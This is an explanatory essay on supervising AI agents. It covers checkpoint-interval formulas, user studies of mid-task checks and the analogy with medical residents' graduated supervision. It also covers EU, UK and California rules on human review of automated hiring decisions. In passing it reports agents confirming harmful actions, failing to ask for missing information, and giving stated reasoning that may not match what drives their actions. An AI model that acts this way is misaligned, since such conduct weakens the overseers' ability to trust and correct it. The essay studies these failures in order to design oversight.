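If the owner of our firm checks the supplier accounts only at the end, an early mistake may already have spoiled most of the run, but if she checks every step, she may spend longer on the job than the agent does. She can instead have the agent stop at checkpoints. The best interval between them depends on how long a check takes and how much work an unnoticed error wastes.

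### Deriving the interval

Suppose a check takes k seconds and each of the agent's steps takes s seconds. Each step has a small chance p of an error that spoils all the work after it. The owner checks every n steps, and when she finds an error, the agent redoes the work from that point.

Spread over n steps, a check costs k/n seconds per step. The chance of an error among those steps is about p·n. On average it falls halfway through, so the agent has to redo n/2 steps, which takes s·n/2 seconds. The expected rework is therefore p·n × s·n/2 for the whole interval, or p·s·n/2 per step:

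cost per step ≈ k/n + p·s·n/2

A longer interval reduces the first term and increases the second. The total is lowest where its derivative, −k/n² + p·s/2, equals zero:

n = √(2k/(p·s))

In the supplier accounts, a step takes 24 seconds and 1% of steps are errors. If a check takes 30 seconds, the best interval is √(60/0.24), or about 16 steps, which is just over six minutes. Over the whole run of 300 steps, the costs are:

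| Check every | Time spent on checks | Time spent on rework | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 step | 150 minutes | 1 minute | 151 minutes |
| 8 steps | 19 minutes | 5 minutes | 24 minutes |
| 16 steps | 9 minutes | 10 minutes | 19 minutes |
| 32 steps | 5 minutes | 19 minutes | 24 minutes |
| 300 steps | 30 seconds | 180 minutes | 181 minutes |

Checking twice or half as often as is ideal raises the cost by only about a quarter, so the owner's estimate of p can be wrong by a factor of four without doing much harm.

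Engineers have long used the same formula to decide how often a large computer should save its work. *Optimal Checkpoint Interval with Availability as an Objective Function* (Saxena, Hukerikar and colleagues, 2024) traces it to a 1974 paper by J. W. Young, who put the best interval at √(2 × average time between failures × time to save). Our agent makes an error every 40 minutes on average, so Young's version also gives just over six minutes.

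Existing systems tend to stop sooner. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* cites a study of 86 deployed systems, 68% of which ran for at most ten steps before an intervention. Stopping every ten steps would be right for our owner if 2.5% of the agent's steps were errors.

### When the assumptions fail

The formula assumes that the agent can redo whatever went wrong. A checkpoint six minutes later doesn't help with the misdirected email, because nobody can take it back, but it would still leave the owner more than 20 minutes to call the bank about the payment.

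It also assumes that every error spoils later work, which isn't true of the supplier accounts. The agent can put one invoice in the wrong category and still enter the next one correctly, so finding that error early saves no later work. If only one error in four spoils later work, p falls to 0.25% and the best interval doubles to 32 steps.

The owner may also miss an error when she checks. Suppose she notices it with probability q at each check. A missed error keeps spoiling work until a later check catches it, so the average rework rises from n/2 steps to n(1/q − 1/2). If she notices half the errors at each check, the best interval shrinks to about 9 steps. This assumes that a later check can catch an error that an earlier one missed, which it can't if she doesn't know the supplier's account number. Missed errors also get into saved copies of the work, which is why Saxena and colleagues advise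 keeping more than one saved copy.

The last assumption is that she loses no time beyond the check itself when she interrupts her own work. If she needs another minute after each check to get back into that work, k rises to 90 seconds and the best interval rises to 27 steps. The formula also treats a minute of her time as equal to a minute of the agent's. If hers is worth four times as much, the best interval rises from the original 16 steps to 32.

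Adjusting for errors that don't spread, for interruptions and for the value of the owner's time gives an interval of about 110 steps, or 44 minutes. So she should probably check much less often than every six minutes, as long as something else protects the emails and payments.

The checks need not be evenly spaced. *The Critical Horizon* (2026) finds that even spacing is best when all steps are alike, but not when some lose more information than others. Luo and Ding (2026), in *Nonuniformity Principle in Human-AI Coworking*, consider work such as a long report, where the reviewer rereads a growing draft at every check. They prove that, under their assumptions, the gaps between checks should stay the same or grow as the work proceeds. In their tests, language models stood in for the human reviewer. Ten web pages scored 7.74 out of 10 with checks after steps 1, 3 and 6, and 7.56 with evenly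 spaced checks. The difference in quality is too small to mean much, but the evenly spaced checks required about 50% more reading. Our owner would gain less from an uneven schedule, because she needs to read only the new entries each time.

### A test with people

In *When Should Users Check?*, Zhou, Roy and colleagues (2026) studied checks partway through an agent's task. They first observed and interviewed eight participants, who used existing agents for five tasks, such as copying invoices into a spreadsheet. The participants checked every step of the first task and only the final result of the other four. One said of checking every step, "I'd rather do it myself," but seven disliked checking only at the end.

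When participants checked an agent's work, they usually followed the same four steps:

1. **Confirm.** They compared the result with what they had wanted.
2. **Diagnose.** If it looked wrong, they went through the record from the beginning to find the first error.
3. **Correct.** They told the agent how to fix it.
4. **Redo.** They waited while the agent repeated the work from that point.

Participants reached diagnosis in 35 of the 40 runs and correction in 33. In three runs of a cooking game, they could see that the result was wrong but couldn't find the first error, partly because they had expected the agent to correct itself.

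Zhou and colleagues built a model that places checkpoints to minimise the expected time these four steps take. It works backwards from the end of the task. For each step the user might have confirmed last, it compares the expected time to finish under every possible next checkpoint. Unlike the simple formula, the model includes the time needed to find an error and allows each step to have its own error rate. The two roughly agree in simple cases. For a 16-step task with a 1% error rate, 10-second steps and 10-second checks, the model schedules only a final check, and the formula gives an interval of 14 steps.

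The researchers then tested the model's schedule against a single check at the end. Forty-eight people supervised a simulated agent on shopping, image editing and the cooking game, using both schedules for each. Intermediate checks reduced the average time from 265 to 229 seconds, or by 13.5%, and 39 of the 48 participants preferred them. The benefit depended on where the error occurred:

| Position of the error | Change in total time with intermediate checks |
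|---|---|
| Early | About 29% less |
| Middle | About 2% less |
| Late | 4.5% more |

Participants spent more time confirming but less on diagnosis and rework. Each confirmation was also 38% quicker, since they had fewer steps to consider.

These conditions favoured frequent checks. The researchers set the schedule for error rates of 7% to 12.5% per step, and six of each participant's seven runs contained an error. Participants also had nothing else to do while the agent worked, so checkpoints didn't interrupt other work. That may be why 77% of them disagreed that the checks had disrupted their flow. The agent was working for about 78% of the measured time, and that time matters less to an owner who is busy elsewhere.

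In simulations, the model's schedule was only slightly faster than the best of a range of schedules that placed checks at random. The number of checks seems to matter more than their exact positions, at least when the steps are alike.

### Checking before risky actions

A fixed interval between checks is easy to set up but doesn't adjust for what the agent is about to do. *Cadence* (2026) describes a partial remedy for coding agents, in which an automated inspector waits longer between checks while the work is going well and returns to the shortest interval after serious trouble. The remedy is partial because good progress on one task, such as editing a spreadsheet, doesn't make the next action, such as sending an email, safe.

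A risk-based rule instead requires step approval for particular kinds of action, no matter how recently someone checked. *Morae* (2025), for example, includes instructions for an agent to ask before making a purchase or sending a message, but not before putting an item in a shopping cart. Shi and DiFranzo would also concentrate checks on actions that affect people other than the user, which would cover the price list.

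The main argument for such rules is that there is limited time to undo an action. An experiment in *SEAM* (2026) also gives some direct evidence, although the agents had to check themselves. The experiment replayed each run up to the page where the agent was about to commit to something. The agent was then asked whether to submit or stop. When asked, agents confirmed harmful actions 5 to 12 percentage points less often, and their completion rate for harmless work fell by less than 3 points.

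The question reduced harmful confirmations by 17 to 27 points when the warning sign was on the page in front of the agent. It made almost no difference when the agent had read the crucial fact several steps earlier, in the email that requested the task. People may have the same difficulty, so a prompt for our owner to approve the price list should show her the supplier's request next to the address.

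### Checking when the agent is unsure

Software could also alert the owner when the agent is likely to fail. An agent's stated confidence is a poor guide to whether it will succeed, but *Do Agents Know When They Succeed?* (2026) finds a far more reliable signal in the model's internal activity.

Even an accurate warning that an agent is likely to fail doesn't show whether a person can help. In *Calibration Is Not Control*, Zhang, Wan and colleagues (2026) replayed agents' runs in a simulated environment and compared three options from the same point: continuing, handing over to an expert, and giving up. When the predicted risk of failure was above 70%, handing over was best in 46% of cases and giving up was best in 48%, so handing over in the latter cases would have wasted the expert's time.

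They then trained a controller to predict how much a handover would help, rather than how likely the agent was to fail. On 300 new tasks, it handed over less often than a controller that used the risk of failure (35% of the time compared with 48%), and more of the tasks succeeded (45% compared with 37%). The helper in this test was a stronger AI model, not a person, and the approach gained little on two sets of reasoning problems. Still, the distinction applies to our firm, because the owner can help an agent that doesn't know which category to use, but not one that is stuck because a bank website has stopped working.

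### Agents that ask for help

An agent can also decide for itself when to ask. *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)* (Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues, 2026) tested this on 300 programming and database tasks. Each task had three to five necessary pieces of information removed or obscured, and the agent could ask a simulated person for them.

Four leading models of early 2026 solved 86% to 91% of the database tasks when they had all the information, but 5% to 39% when they had to ask for what was missing. On the programming tasks, their success rate fell from 67–85% to less than 10%. The agents found 14% to 61% of the gaps, depending on the model and the kind of task, and many of their questions were irrelevant.

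The researchers chose tasks that agents could rarely solve without asking, so agents will fail less often in ordinary work. Newer models may also ask better questions, and the researchers trained a smaller model to do so. But if an owner had relied on these agents to ask, they would have asked some unnecessary questions and left out many important ones.

Agents can also misjudge when to stop. *Knowing When to Stop* (2026) distinguishes between agents that keep trying after they have enough evidence that they are stuck and agents that hand over a problem they could still have solved.

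### Asking before the work starts

The value of an answer depends on when the agent gets it. Gulati, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right*, left information out of agents' instructions and supplied it at different points in the run. In one set of short tasks, they measured how often at least one of three attempts succeeded:

| When the agent received the information | Missing goal | Missing input, such as which data to use |
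|---|---|---|
| From the start | 80% | 57% |
| 10% of the way through | 78% | 46% |
| 30% | 50% | 36% |
| 50% | 44% | 36% |
| 70% | 39% | 32% |
| Never | 40% | 33% |

An agent that had misunderstood the goal needed to be told almost immediately. The pattern was weaker in the other two sets of tasks, and in code repair even very late answers helped. According to the paper's abstract, information supplied after the midpoint is worse than none, but the paper's tables don't support that as a general rule.

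When agents decided for themselves when to ask for clarification about goals, they asked too late. In 300 other sessions, one model asked in 52%, on average 43% of the way through. A second asked in 23%, about halfway through, and a third never asked.

Reviewing the plan raises the question about goals at the start, and Claude Code's users seem to take plans more seriously than requests for single actions. But many gaps appear only once work begins. In Trinh and colleagues' database tasks, one model found 61% of the gaps when it could explore the database and only 11% from the task description alone. So the owner should approve the plan and also check the first few invoices, when the agent has seen the real data but has little work to redo.

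### Interruptions and routine

A check also interrupts whatever the owner is doing. Gulati and colleagues cite earlier experiments in which the harm from an interruption depended on when it came. A checkpoint can wait until she reaches a natural break, but until then the agent must either sit idle or keep working and risk having more to redo.

A clear question shortens the interruption. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) advises that a request state what is at stake, list the options, recommend one, explain why the system can't decide, and ask a question the person can answer in one line. By the paper's test, these requests succeed if engineers don't learn to ignore them. Recommending an option could work against this, because engineers can agree to it without thinking.

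People who check often can stop paying attention, just as people who answer many permission requests stop reading them. The simple formula leaves this out because it assumes that checks are equally good however frequent they are. Suppose that the owner catches every error when she checks every 16 steps, but only half of them when she checks every 8. Checking more often would then raise the total time from 19 minutes to 33. Zhou and colleagues' sessions lasted about 15 minutes, so participants had little time to become inattentive.

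Combining triggers carelessly makes this worse. If the owner approves each of the 30 emails and payments separately and also checks every 16 steps, the agent will interrupt her about 49 times in two hours. If the agent instead held the emails and payments for a checkpoint every 100 steps, it would interrupt her three times, and she would review about ten items each time before they were sent.

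## What does medical training show about loosening supervision by degrees?

The owner of our firm may want to check the agent less as it builds a good record. Hospitals face a similar decision with residents, doctors who treat patients while training in a specialty. A resident starts under close supervision and must be able to work alone by the end of training, so someone has to decide when to stop watching.

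### Three levels of supervision

The Accreditation Council for Graduate Medical Education (ACGME) accredits residency programmes in the United States. ACGME's *Common Program Requirements (Residency) including FAQs* (2026) define three levels of supervision:

| Level | What the supervising physician does | Nearest equivalent with an agent |
|---|---|---|
| Direct supervision | Is physically present "during the key portions of the patient interaction", or monitors the care at the same time through a video link or similar technology | Live supervision |
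| Indirect supervision | Does not watch or listen, but is immediately available for guidance and can come to supervise directly | Unattended execution with a person on call |
| Oversight | Is available to review the care and give feedback after the resident has delivered it | After-the-fact review |

ACGME uses "oversight" only for the loosest level of supervision, whereas AI researchers use it for all three levels. Even direct supervision requires the physician to watch only the key portions. ACGME added the video link later, as its *Common Program Requirements Section VI Implementation Dates* (2017) still defined direct supervision as the physician being physically present with the resident and patient.

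First-year residents must start under direct supervision. After that, the level of supervision depends on the resident's training and ability and how ill the patient is, so a resident who usually works alone may have a supervisor beside her for a difficult case. The programme director and faculty decide how much authority she gets. They must also specify when she has to contact a supervisor, so this isn't left entirely to her judgement. ACGME's *Common Program Requirements (Residency) Tracked Changes Copy* (2026), a draft revision from September 2026, would require each programme to have a written policy on how it assesses whether a resident is ready for more independence.

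### Trusting someone with a task

In 2005, the Dutch education researcher Olle ten Cate proposed that training programmes decide separately for each task how much supervision a trainee needs. He called such a task an entrustable professional activity, a unit of work that supervisors can hand over once a trainee has shown she can do it. Entrustment is the decision to let her do it with a given amount of supervision. *Medical education and training within congenital cardiology* gives examples that range from taking a patient's history to draining fluid from around the heart. A trainee may be ready to take a history alone long before she can drain the fluid.

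Ten Cate's scale has five levels. The trainee first observes, then does the task with a supervisor in the room, then with one who can come quickly, then alone. At the fifth level she supervises others. The cardiology paper uses a four-level version that ends with working alone.

Programmes also have to decide how large a task should be. *Developing entrustable professional activities for family medicine training in South Africa* describes a move from single clinical skills to larger units, such as running a primary care clinic. The programme wanted only 30 to 40 of these units over four years, because several assessors had to observe each one in the workplace over time. For our firm, "the supplier accounts" would be too large, since it combines harmless spreadsheet entries with payments. Separate decisions about entries, emails and payments would be more useful.

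### An entrustment decision

Suppose a cardiology trainee is learning right heart catheterisation, in which a doctor passes a thin tube through a vein into the right side of the heart to measure pressures there. She has done several with a cardiologist beside her. Now another patient needs one, and the cardiologist on duty has to decide whether she can do it while he stays next door.

This is an ad hoc decision. The cardiologist considers what he has seen of the trainee's work, how tired she looks, how ill the patient is and how quickly he could reach her if she needed help. His permission covers only this patient, and the next cardiologist may decide differently.

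A group of supervisors makes the formal decision after reviewing evidence collected over months. They look at procedures of increasing difficulty, observed by different assessors, and at how she dealt with complications. They can also ask what she would do if the tube set off an abnormal heart rhythm, which she may not have faced yet. If they are satisfied, they give her standing permission to work at a certain level. A cardiologist can still supervise her more closely when a patient is unusually ill.

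Using several assessors matters because people disagree about how much supervision is enough. According to *Micromanagement During Clinical Supervision*, residents tend to want less of it than their supervising physicians want to give.

People who use agents often make only ad hoc decisions about supervision. Experienced Claude Code users, for example, rely more on automatic approval, but they can switch it on without first reviewing the agent's record. The owner could make a formal decision by keeping a list of the agent's payments and setting a date to review it with her accountant.

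### Does closer supervision prevent errors?

Finn, Metlay and colleagues (2018), in *Effect of Increased Inpatient Attending Physician Supervision on Medical Errors, Patient Safety*, tested closer supervision in a nine-month trial at Massachusetts General Hospital. The trial covered 1,259 patients and 22 attending physicians, the senior doctors responsible for patients' care. The attending physicians joined the residents' daily rounds of patients already on the ward in one arrangement, and were available but did not join in the other. Each physician worked under both arrangements, in random order.

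| | Attending available | Attending on rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Medical errors per 1,000 patient-days | 107.6 | 91.1 |
| First-year residents who felt autonomous | 91% | 72% |
| Senior residents who felt autonomous | 97% | 58% |
| First-year residents who felt efficient | 73% | 55% |
| Time first-year residents spent speaking on rounds | 64 minutes | 55 minutes |

The error rate was 15% lower with the attending on rounds, but the difference was not statistically significant. By a rough calculation from the published margins of error, the true effect could be anything from about 35% fewer errors to 11% more, so the trial doesn't rule out an effect from closer supervision. Kulkarni, in *No reduction in medical errors with increased direct supervision of resident teams*, calls it a small study and concludes that "the jury is still out".

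The two arrangements were also quite similar. Claire Ciarkowski, a hospital physician at the University of Utah, points out that in both arrangements the team discussed new patients at the bedside, and that attendings who did not join rounds still discussed the other patients with the resident. The trial compared two ways of following up on patients whom an attending had already seen. Attendings rated the quality of care higher when they had joined the rounds, but their ratings are weak evidence that their supervision worked, as were people's feelings of control over Yan's simulated assistant.

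Kerlin, Small and colleagues (2013), in *A Randomized Trial of Nighttime Physician Staffing in an Intensive Care Unit*, studied a different kind of extra supervision. For a year at a Philadelphia hospital, they randomly assigned each week to one of two night arrangements. In some weeks, an intensivist (a specialist in intensive care) worked in the unit with the residents from 7 p.m. to 7 a.m. In the others, the residents could phone the daytime intensivists at home, who received a median of two calls a night.

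The 1,598 patients left intensive care at almost the same rate with or without an intensivist present at night. The trial had an 86% chance of detecting a 20% higher discharge rate with the night intensivist, and its results make an improvement of more than about 9% unlikely. Deaths in the unit were similar, at 19% with the intensivist present and 18% without. Kerlin and colleagues found no clear benefit for the sickest patients or during the months when residents were least experienced.

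They suggest that good daytime care may have left little to improve, that residents who could phone for help may have done as well as an intensivist at the bedside, or that handing patients to another doctor at night may have cancelled out some of the benefit. The intensivist may also have saved too few patients for the trial to detect. If the intensivist's presence prevented one death in every 200 patients, that would be about four deaths among the 820 patients in that group. Since 154 of them died in intensive care, chance could easily hide a difference of four.

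Both trials added supervision for residents who already had a good deal of it, so neither can show what would happen if a hospital took the existing supervision away. Kerlin and colleagues cite an observational study in which night intensivists were associated with lower death rates in units where intensivists did not routinely treat patients by day, but not in units where they did. The hospitals may have differed in other ways, but the pattern suggests that an extra supervisor helps most where there was little supervision before.

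*A systematic review of the effects of residency training on patient outcomes*, which predates both trials, found few studies linking training to patient outcomes. It identified the start of the academic year and residents' progress through training as the most promising places to improve those outcomes. Both are reasons to match supervision to experience, though the review doesn't show how quickly to loosen it.

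For our firm, the trials suggest that if the owner already approves payments and reviews the spreadsheet, watching the rest of the run may add little. But the trials give her no reason to stop approving payments.

### What carries over to agents

Doing one task well is limited evidence that an agent or a resident will do another well, so it makes sense to trust either with one task at a time. The owner might stop checking the agent's spreadsheet entries in the second week but still approve every payment in the second year.

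A record of past work is useful too, but she would need a long one. Suppose she has checked 30 payments and found no errors. An agent that gets 10% of payments wrong would get all 30 right only 4% of the time, so this agent's error rate is probably lower than that. But an agent that gets 1% wrong would get all 30 right 74% of the time. She would need about 300 correct payments in a row to be as confident that the error rate is below 1%. This assumes that she notices every error and that the payments resemble the ones still to come.

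Supervisors don't need to see a trainee do 300 catheterisations, because they can also judge how she works and question her about unfamiliar situations. An agent's answers to such questions are less reliable evidence, since its stated reasoning may not match what drives its actions. But the owner can test an agent in a way no hospital could test a trainee, by running it on hundreds of old invoices without moving any money and including the rare cases that worry her.

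A supervisor on call helps only if the agent calls. In the experiments by Trinh and colleagues, agents often failed to ask for information they needed. Specifying when agents must contact a supervisor, as ACGME does for residents, would work better than relying on their judgement. For example, the software could stop any payment to an account the firm has not used before.

One reason for loosening supervision of residents doesn't apply to AI agents. Residents need to practise making decisions because they will soon have to make them alone, so the loss of autonomy in Finn and colleagues' trial was a drawback. An agent doesn't need independence to complete its training, so its owner has to weigh only the time she saves, any delay to the work and the errors she might miss.

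### New versions, identical copies and no accountability

Patil, Karabacak and colleagues (2026), in *Generative Language Models in Medical Education*, propose using entrustment to decide what AI may do in medical schools, but they explain where the comparison with trainees fails. They argue that an AI system, unlike a trainee, doesn't learn from its supervisor and isn't morally accountable for what happens, and that it may get worse without warning when a developer updates the model. The claim about learning is a little too strong for some agents, which can store a correction as an instruction for later runs. But while correcting a trainee's mistake might improve her judgement in similar cases, supervisors shouldn't assume the same of an agent.

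Updates are a more serious problem. If the supplier replaces the model after 300 correct payments, the owner's record describes an agent she no longer uses. She could keep a set of old payments whose correct details she knows, test the new version on them, and go back to approving every payment until it passes. She can only do this if the supplier tells her about the change.

Copies of an agent also share their faults. A resident who misunderstands a drug dose endangers her own patients, and a colleague who learned it correctly may notice. A version of an agent that misreads a certain kind of credit note can make the same mistake at every firm that uses it. But because the copies are identical, the supplier can combine evidence from thousands of firms and find a rare fault much sooner than any one firm could. That evidence is still little help in judging how the agent handles our firm's own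 category rules or unusual suppliers.

Accountability affects how people behave as well as who takes the blame. A resident who hides a mistake can lose her job or her licence, which gives her a reason to ask for help when she is unsure. ACGME holds the attending ultimately responsible for the patient, but says that every physician shares the responsibility. An agent's owner can't share responsibility with the agent. *Separating Capability from Permission* (2026) therefore defines an agent's allowed autonomy by how much accountability the organisation is willing to take on, so the agent may be allowed much less autonomy than its abilities would suggest. The paper describes five levels of autonomy and predicts that most applications will stay within the first three. At the third, agents carry out several steps under human supervision, while the two higher levels rely on rules set beforehand.

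### Promotion and demotion for agents

Patil and colleagues sort uses of AI in medical education into six levels by how much damage an unreviewed error could do. Level 0 covers uses they would not allow, such as letting AI alone decide grades or admissions. The other levels run from clerical help to advice on which trainees may need support, with stricter controls at each step. Patil and colleagues build on work by Gin and colleagues, who proposed judging AI tools by their ability, integrity and benevolence, much as supervisors judge trainees. Patil and colleagues instead ask whether an institution can safely delegate a particular function. This is easier to apply to an agent. If the agent makes payments, for example, its owner can measure how often it pays the right account without deciding whether software can have integrity.

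Some proposals would never let AI work without supervision, as an independent doctor does. *From Black-Box Confidence to Measurable Trust in Clinical AI* (2026) would let a clinical system act directly only in clearly defined uses, with continued supervision and after extensive evidence of safety. Feng and colleagues suggest certificates for agents' levels of autonomy, which could save each firm from testing an agent from scratch but would need renewing whenever the model changed.

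*The Digital Apprentice* (2026) describes the scheme closest to entrustment in medicine. An agent starts by observing and has a separate level of autonomy for each skill. To move up a level, it normally needs evidence of competence and a person's recorded authorisation, but the first step up from observing requires only a set number of sessions and the authorisation. When the quality of its work falls, the system moves it down automatically.

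Making promotion slower than demotion suits agents, because an unnecessary demotion gives the owner some extra checking to do, while a mistaken promotion could cost her a payment. But automatic demotion works only if something detects the fall in quality. If the agent starts sending price lists to the wrong suppliers and nobody notices, its record will still look perfect. Even after the owner stops approving the emails, she would need to keep checking a sample of them against the suppliers' requests.

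## Does reviewing afterwards satisfy the law?

Under the European Union's AI Act, the owner of our firm can check as few of the agent's emails to suppliers as she likes. The Act requires human oversight only for systems it classes as high-risk, and its list of high-risk uses includes recruitment but not keeping supplier accounts.

Suppose she advertises for a bookkeeper and 200 people apply. On Friday night she has the agent read and score the applications, choose 20 people to interview and write rejections to the other 180. It works from 10 p.m. to 6 a.m., while she sleeps. It rejects an excellent bookkeeper who scored badly because he had spent four years caring for his father. She can let the agent send the rejections overnight, or have the software hold them until she reviews them in the morning.

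### Human review doesn't take a system out of the AI Act

The European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification of high risk AI Annex III* (2026) treat software that scores or ranks job applicants as high-risk, even if recruiters can override it. The classification depends on the system's purpose, so having a person involved doesn't change it. In one example, a person formally reviews the results of software that checks applicants' backgrounds, but in practice the software strongly influences who gets through. Splitting the work among several linked agents doesn't avoid the classification either, because the Commission would assess them together.

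Minor tasks, such as converting CVs to a common format, are exempt. The exemption never applies to profiling, which means using personal data to evaluate someone automatically. The law firm Osborne Clarke notes in *European Commission publishes draft AI Act guidelines on high-risk classification* (2026) that recruitment systems usually involve some profiling.

The owner might take on a developer's duties. According to Data Protection Report's *Is my use case a high risk AI system* (2026), an organisation can become a "provider", the Act's term for a developer, by creating an agent for a high-risk purpose such as sifting CVs. If she buys a finished screening product instead, she is a "deployer" and has fewer duties.

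### What the overseer must be able to do

Under Article 14 of the Act, providers must design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively "during the period in which they are in use". The European Commission's *Article 14*, its online copy of the amended text, lists what overseers must be able to do, "as appropriate and proportionate":

- understand what the system can and cannot do, and monitor its operation for problems;
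- stay aware that people tend to rely too much on a system's output;
- interpret the output correctly;
- decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output;
- intervene in its operation, or bring it to a safe halt with a stop button or something similar.

The provider can build oversight measures into the system, specify measures for the deployer to carry out, or both. Under Article 14(3), the measures must match the system's risks, autonomy and context of use. A tool that ranks ten applications when a recruiter clicks a button could therefore need only light oversight, but an agent that works alone for eight hours and sends emails needs more.

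Article 26 requires deployers to follow the provider's instructions, monitor the system as those instructions describe, and assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. If they have reason to think that the system presents a serious risk even when used as instructed, they must stop using it and inform the provider and the authorities. They must also tell applicants that they are using it. Otherwise they can organise oversight as they like, so the provider's instructions may largely determine whether reviewing afterwards is enough. If the instructions say that someone must be on call while the agent runs, reviewing its work later doesn't satisfy them.

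The Act also requires firms to keep the records that a reviewer needs. Article 12 requires high-risk systems to be able to log events automatically. Providers (Article 19) and deployers (Article 26) must normally keep the logs they control for at least six months. A firm could delete its agent's traces after 90 days for the supplier accounts, but not for the job applications. However, the Act doesn't make keeping logs a substitute for oversight, or require anyone to read them all.

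### Must someone be there while the agent runs?

These articles don't specify whether a person must watch a high-risk system continuously or whether reviewing its output afterwards is enough. Both readings have support in the text.

On the more permissive reading, the owner can review the work in the morning as long as nothing has taken effect. Article 14 sets out what people must be *able* to do, and they can only override or disregard an output that already exists. "During the period in which they are in use" could also mean the months in which the firm uses the agent, rather than every minute of a run.

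Article 14(5) gives this reading some support. It applies to remote biometric identification, such as recognising a face in a crowd from camera footage. The deployer may not act on a match until at least two competent people have each confirmed it. (EU or national law can waive this for policing, migration, border control and asylum where it would be disproportionate.) Here the lawmakers did specify when people must check, between the output and the action, and they didn't require anyone to watch the software compare faces. But the two-person check is in addition to the other oversight measures, so it doesn't prove that a check before acting is enough on its own.

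The stricter reading relies on the stop button and the duty to monitor the system's operation. A stop button is little use at 3 a.m. if nobody is awake and no alarm will wake anyone. *Chapter 14*, an online commentary on the Act, lists real-time observation among the requirements. Agent Liability EU's *EU AI Act Article 14 human oversight deployer requirements* argues that oversight includes the ability to intervene before harm occurs, as well as correcting mistakes afterwards.

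The second claim fits the text better than the first. Article 14(2) requires oversight to aim to prevent or minimise risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, which is hard to do once the harm has happened. But the words "real time" don't appear in the article, and a person can prevent a wrongful rejection without watching the agent write it. For example, if the software holds all 180 emails until breakfast, the owner can still stop any of them before they are sent.

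Holding the emails doesn't prevent every harm, though. Suppose the agent searches applicants' social media accounts at 3 a.m. and records that one of them has a chronic illness. By the time someone reviews its work in the morning, it has invaded her privacy. To guard against this, the owner would need a rule that blocks such searches, or an automated monitor that stops the run and alerts someone. The case for reviewing afterwards is therefore strongest when the agent can't do anything harmful until a person releases its work.

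### Dates and missing guidance

The European Parliament and Council of the European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) postponed the duties for high-risk systems. The duties will apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses on the Act's list, including recruitment, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products already covered by other EU safety laws, such as medical devices. A system on the market before the relevant date is exempt until its design changes significantly, but systems meant for public authorities must comply by August 2030 regardless. Suppliers often replace the model behind an agent, and it isn't clear when this would count as a significant change.

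The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) don't settle which reading of Article 14 is right. They cover only how systems are classified and leave the requirements to later guidance. They also aren't binding, because only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively. Technical standards could help, since a provider that follows an official one is presumed to comply. When LexBlog reviewed the standards' progress, three (on risk management, cybersecurity and quality management) were open for public comment, and most of the others were still in preparation.

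### Solely automated decisions

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, already applies to the job applications. Article 22 gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The GDPR's preamble gives online recruitment without human intervention as an example. The AI Act makes human involvement one of the duties that come with a high-risk system, but under Article 22 a person's involvement can mean that the rule doesn't apply at all, so firms have a reason to claim that somebody took part.

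Solely automated decisions are still lawful if they are necessary for a contract, if a law authorises them, or if the person has given explicit consent. When a firm relies on a contract or consent, the person has the right to give their view, contest the decision and have a human intervene. This review happens after the decision, and only if the person asks for it.

The owner would struggle to rely on the contract exception. In guidelines revised in 2018, European data-protection regulators accepted that a business with tens of thousands of applications for one job might need software to produce a shortlist. She has 200 applications, which she could read in ten hours at three minutes each.

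Courts have looked at what people really contributed to a decision. In the SCHUFA case (C-634/21), which the EU's Court of Justice decided in December 2023, the German credit agency SCHUFA calculated the probability that an applicant would repay a loan, and a bank refused the loan. SCHUFA argued that it only supplied the score and that the bank made the decision. The Court held that calculating the score was itself an automated decision if the bank "draws strongly" on the score. According to the German court that referred the case, a low score led to a refusal almost every time. The judges were concerned that applicants would lose the protection of Article 22 if only the bank's step counted.

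The owner runs the agent herself, so her case isn't quite the same. But if she rejects everyone who scores below 60 because of their score, the judgment suggests that clicking the button doesn't make the decision hers. The Court didn't specify how often a person must depart from a score, and it might be right to follow a reliable score most of the time.

In April 2023, the Amsterdam Court of Appeal ruled on Uber's deactivation of drivers' accounts for alleged fraud. An algorithm had flagged the cases, and Uber said that its employees had reviewed them. A lower court had accepted this as human involvement, but the appeal court did not, because Uber had failed to show that its employees' part was much more than purely symbolic. In a related ruling on the same day, it found that another ride company, Ola, used fraud scores and earnings profiles for its drivers in a way that involved automated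 decision-making.

Uber's employees took part before the deactivations, but reviewing early was not enough because Uber lacked proof that the review had any substance. Under the 2018 guidelines, a reviewer needs the authority and competence to change the decision and should consider all the relevant data.

### Britain allows more automated decisions

Britain kept the GDPR when it left the EU, but the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced Article 22. Under the new rules, a decision counts as solely automated if there was "no meaningful human involvement" in taking it. To judge this, firms must consider, among other things, how much the decision relies on profiling.

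The Act also permits many decisions that EU law would prohibit. It still tightly restricts decisions based on sensitive data, such as health or religion. For most others, the firm must tell people about the decision and let them comment on it, contest it and get a human to intervene. A British firm could therefore let its agent reject applicants overnight and review only the cases of those who object, provided it had another lawful basis for using their data. It would have to keep sensitive details out of the decision, which isn't easy when an applicant mentions an illness to explain a career break.

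### California's two sets of rules

California's privacy law mainly covers larger businesses and those that trade in personal data. Its rules on automated decisions apply to significant ones, including hiring. The state's privacy agency, the CPPA, has explained that the rules cover technology that replaces or substantially replaces human decision-making. The law firm Faegre Drinker (2025) quotes the three conditions for human involvement: the reviewer must know how to interpret and use the output, analyse it together with any other relevant information, and have the authority to make or change the decision.

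If a reviewer meets these conditions, the tool falls outside the rules. Otherwise, the business has to give notice and, with some exceptions, let people opt out. One exception applies when people can appeal to a qualified person who can overturn the decision, so a review afterwards can be enough here too.

In September 2026, Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 947, a separate law on discipline and dismissal. Employers may not rely *solely* on an automated system for these decisions. They may rely *primarily* on one if a person corroborates the result, according to National Law Review's *The Robots Are Here! California Enacts AI Restrictions For the Workplace*. The reviewer can use the information behind the output or other evidence, such as personnel records and witness interviews. The employer can't use output that turns out to be inaccurate, misleading or impossible to corroborate. CBS News'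 *Newsom signs laws protecting California workers from AI risks* describes the law more broadly than this, as a ban on relying on AI to decide to fire someone.

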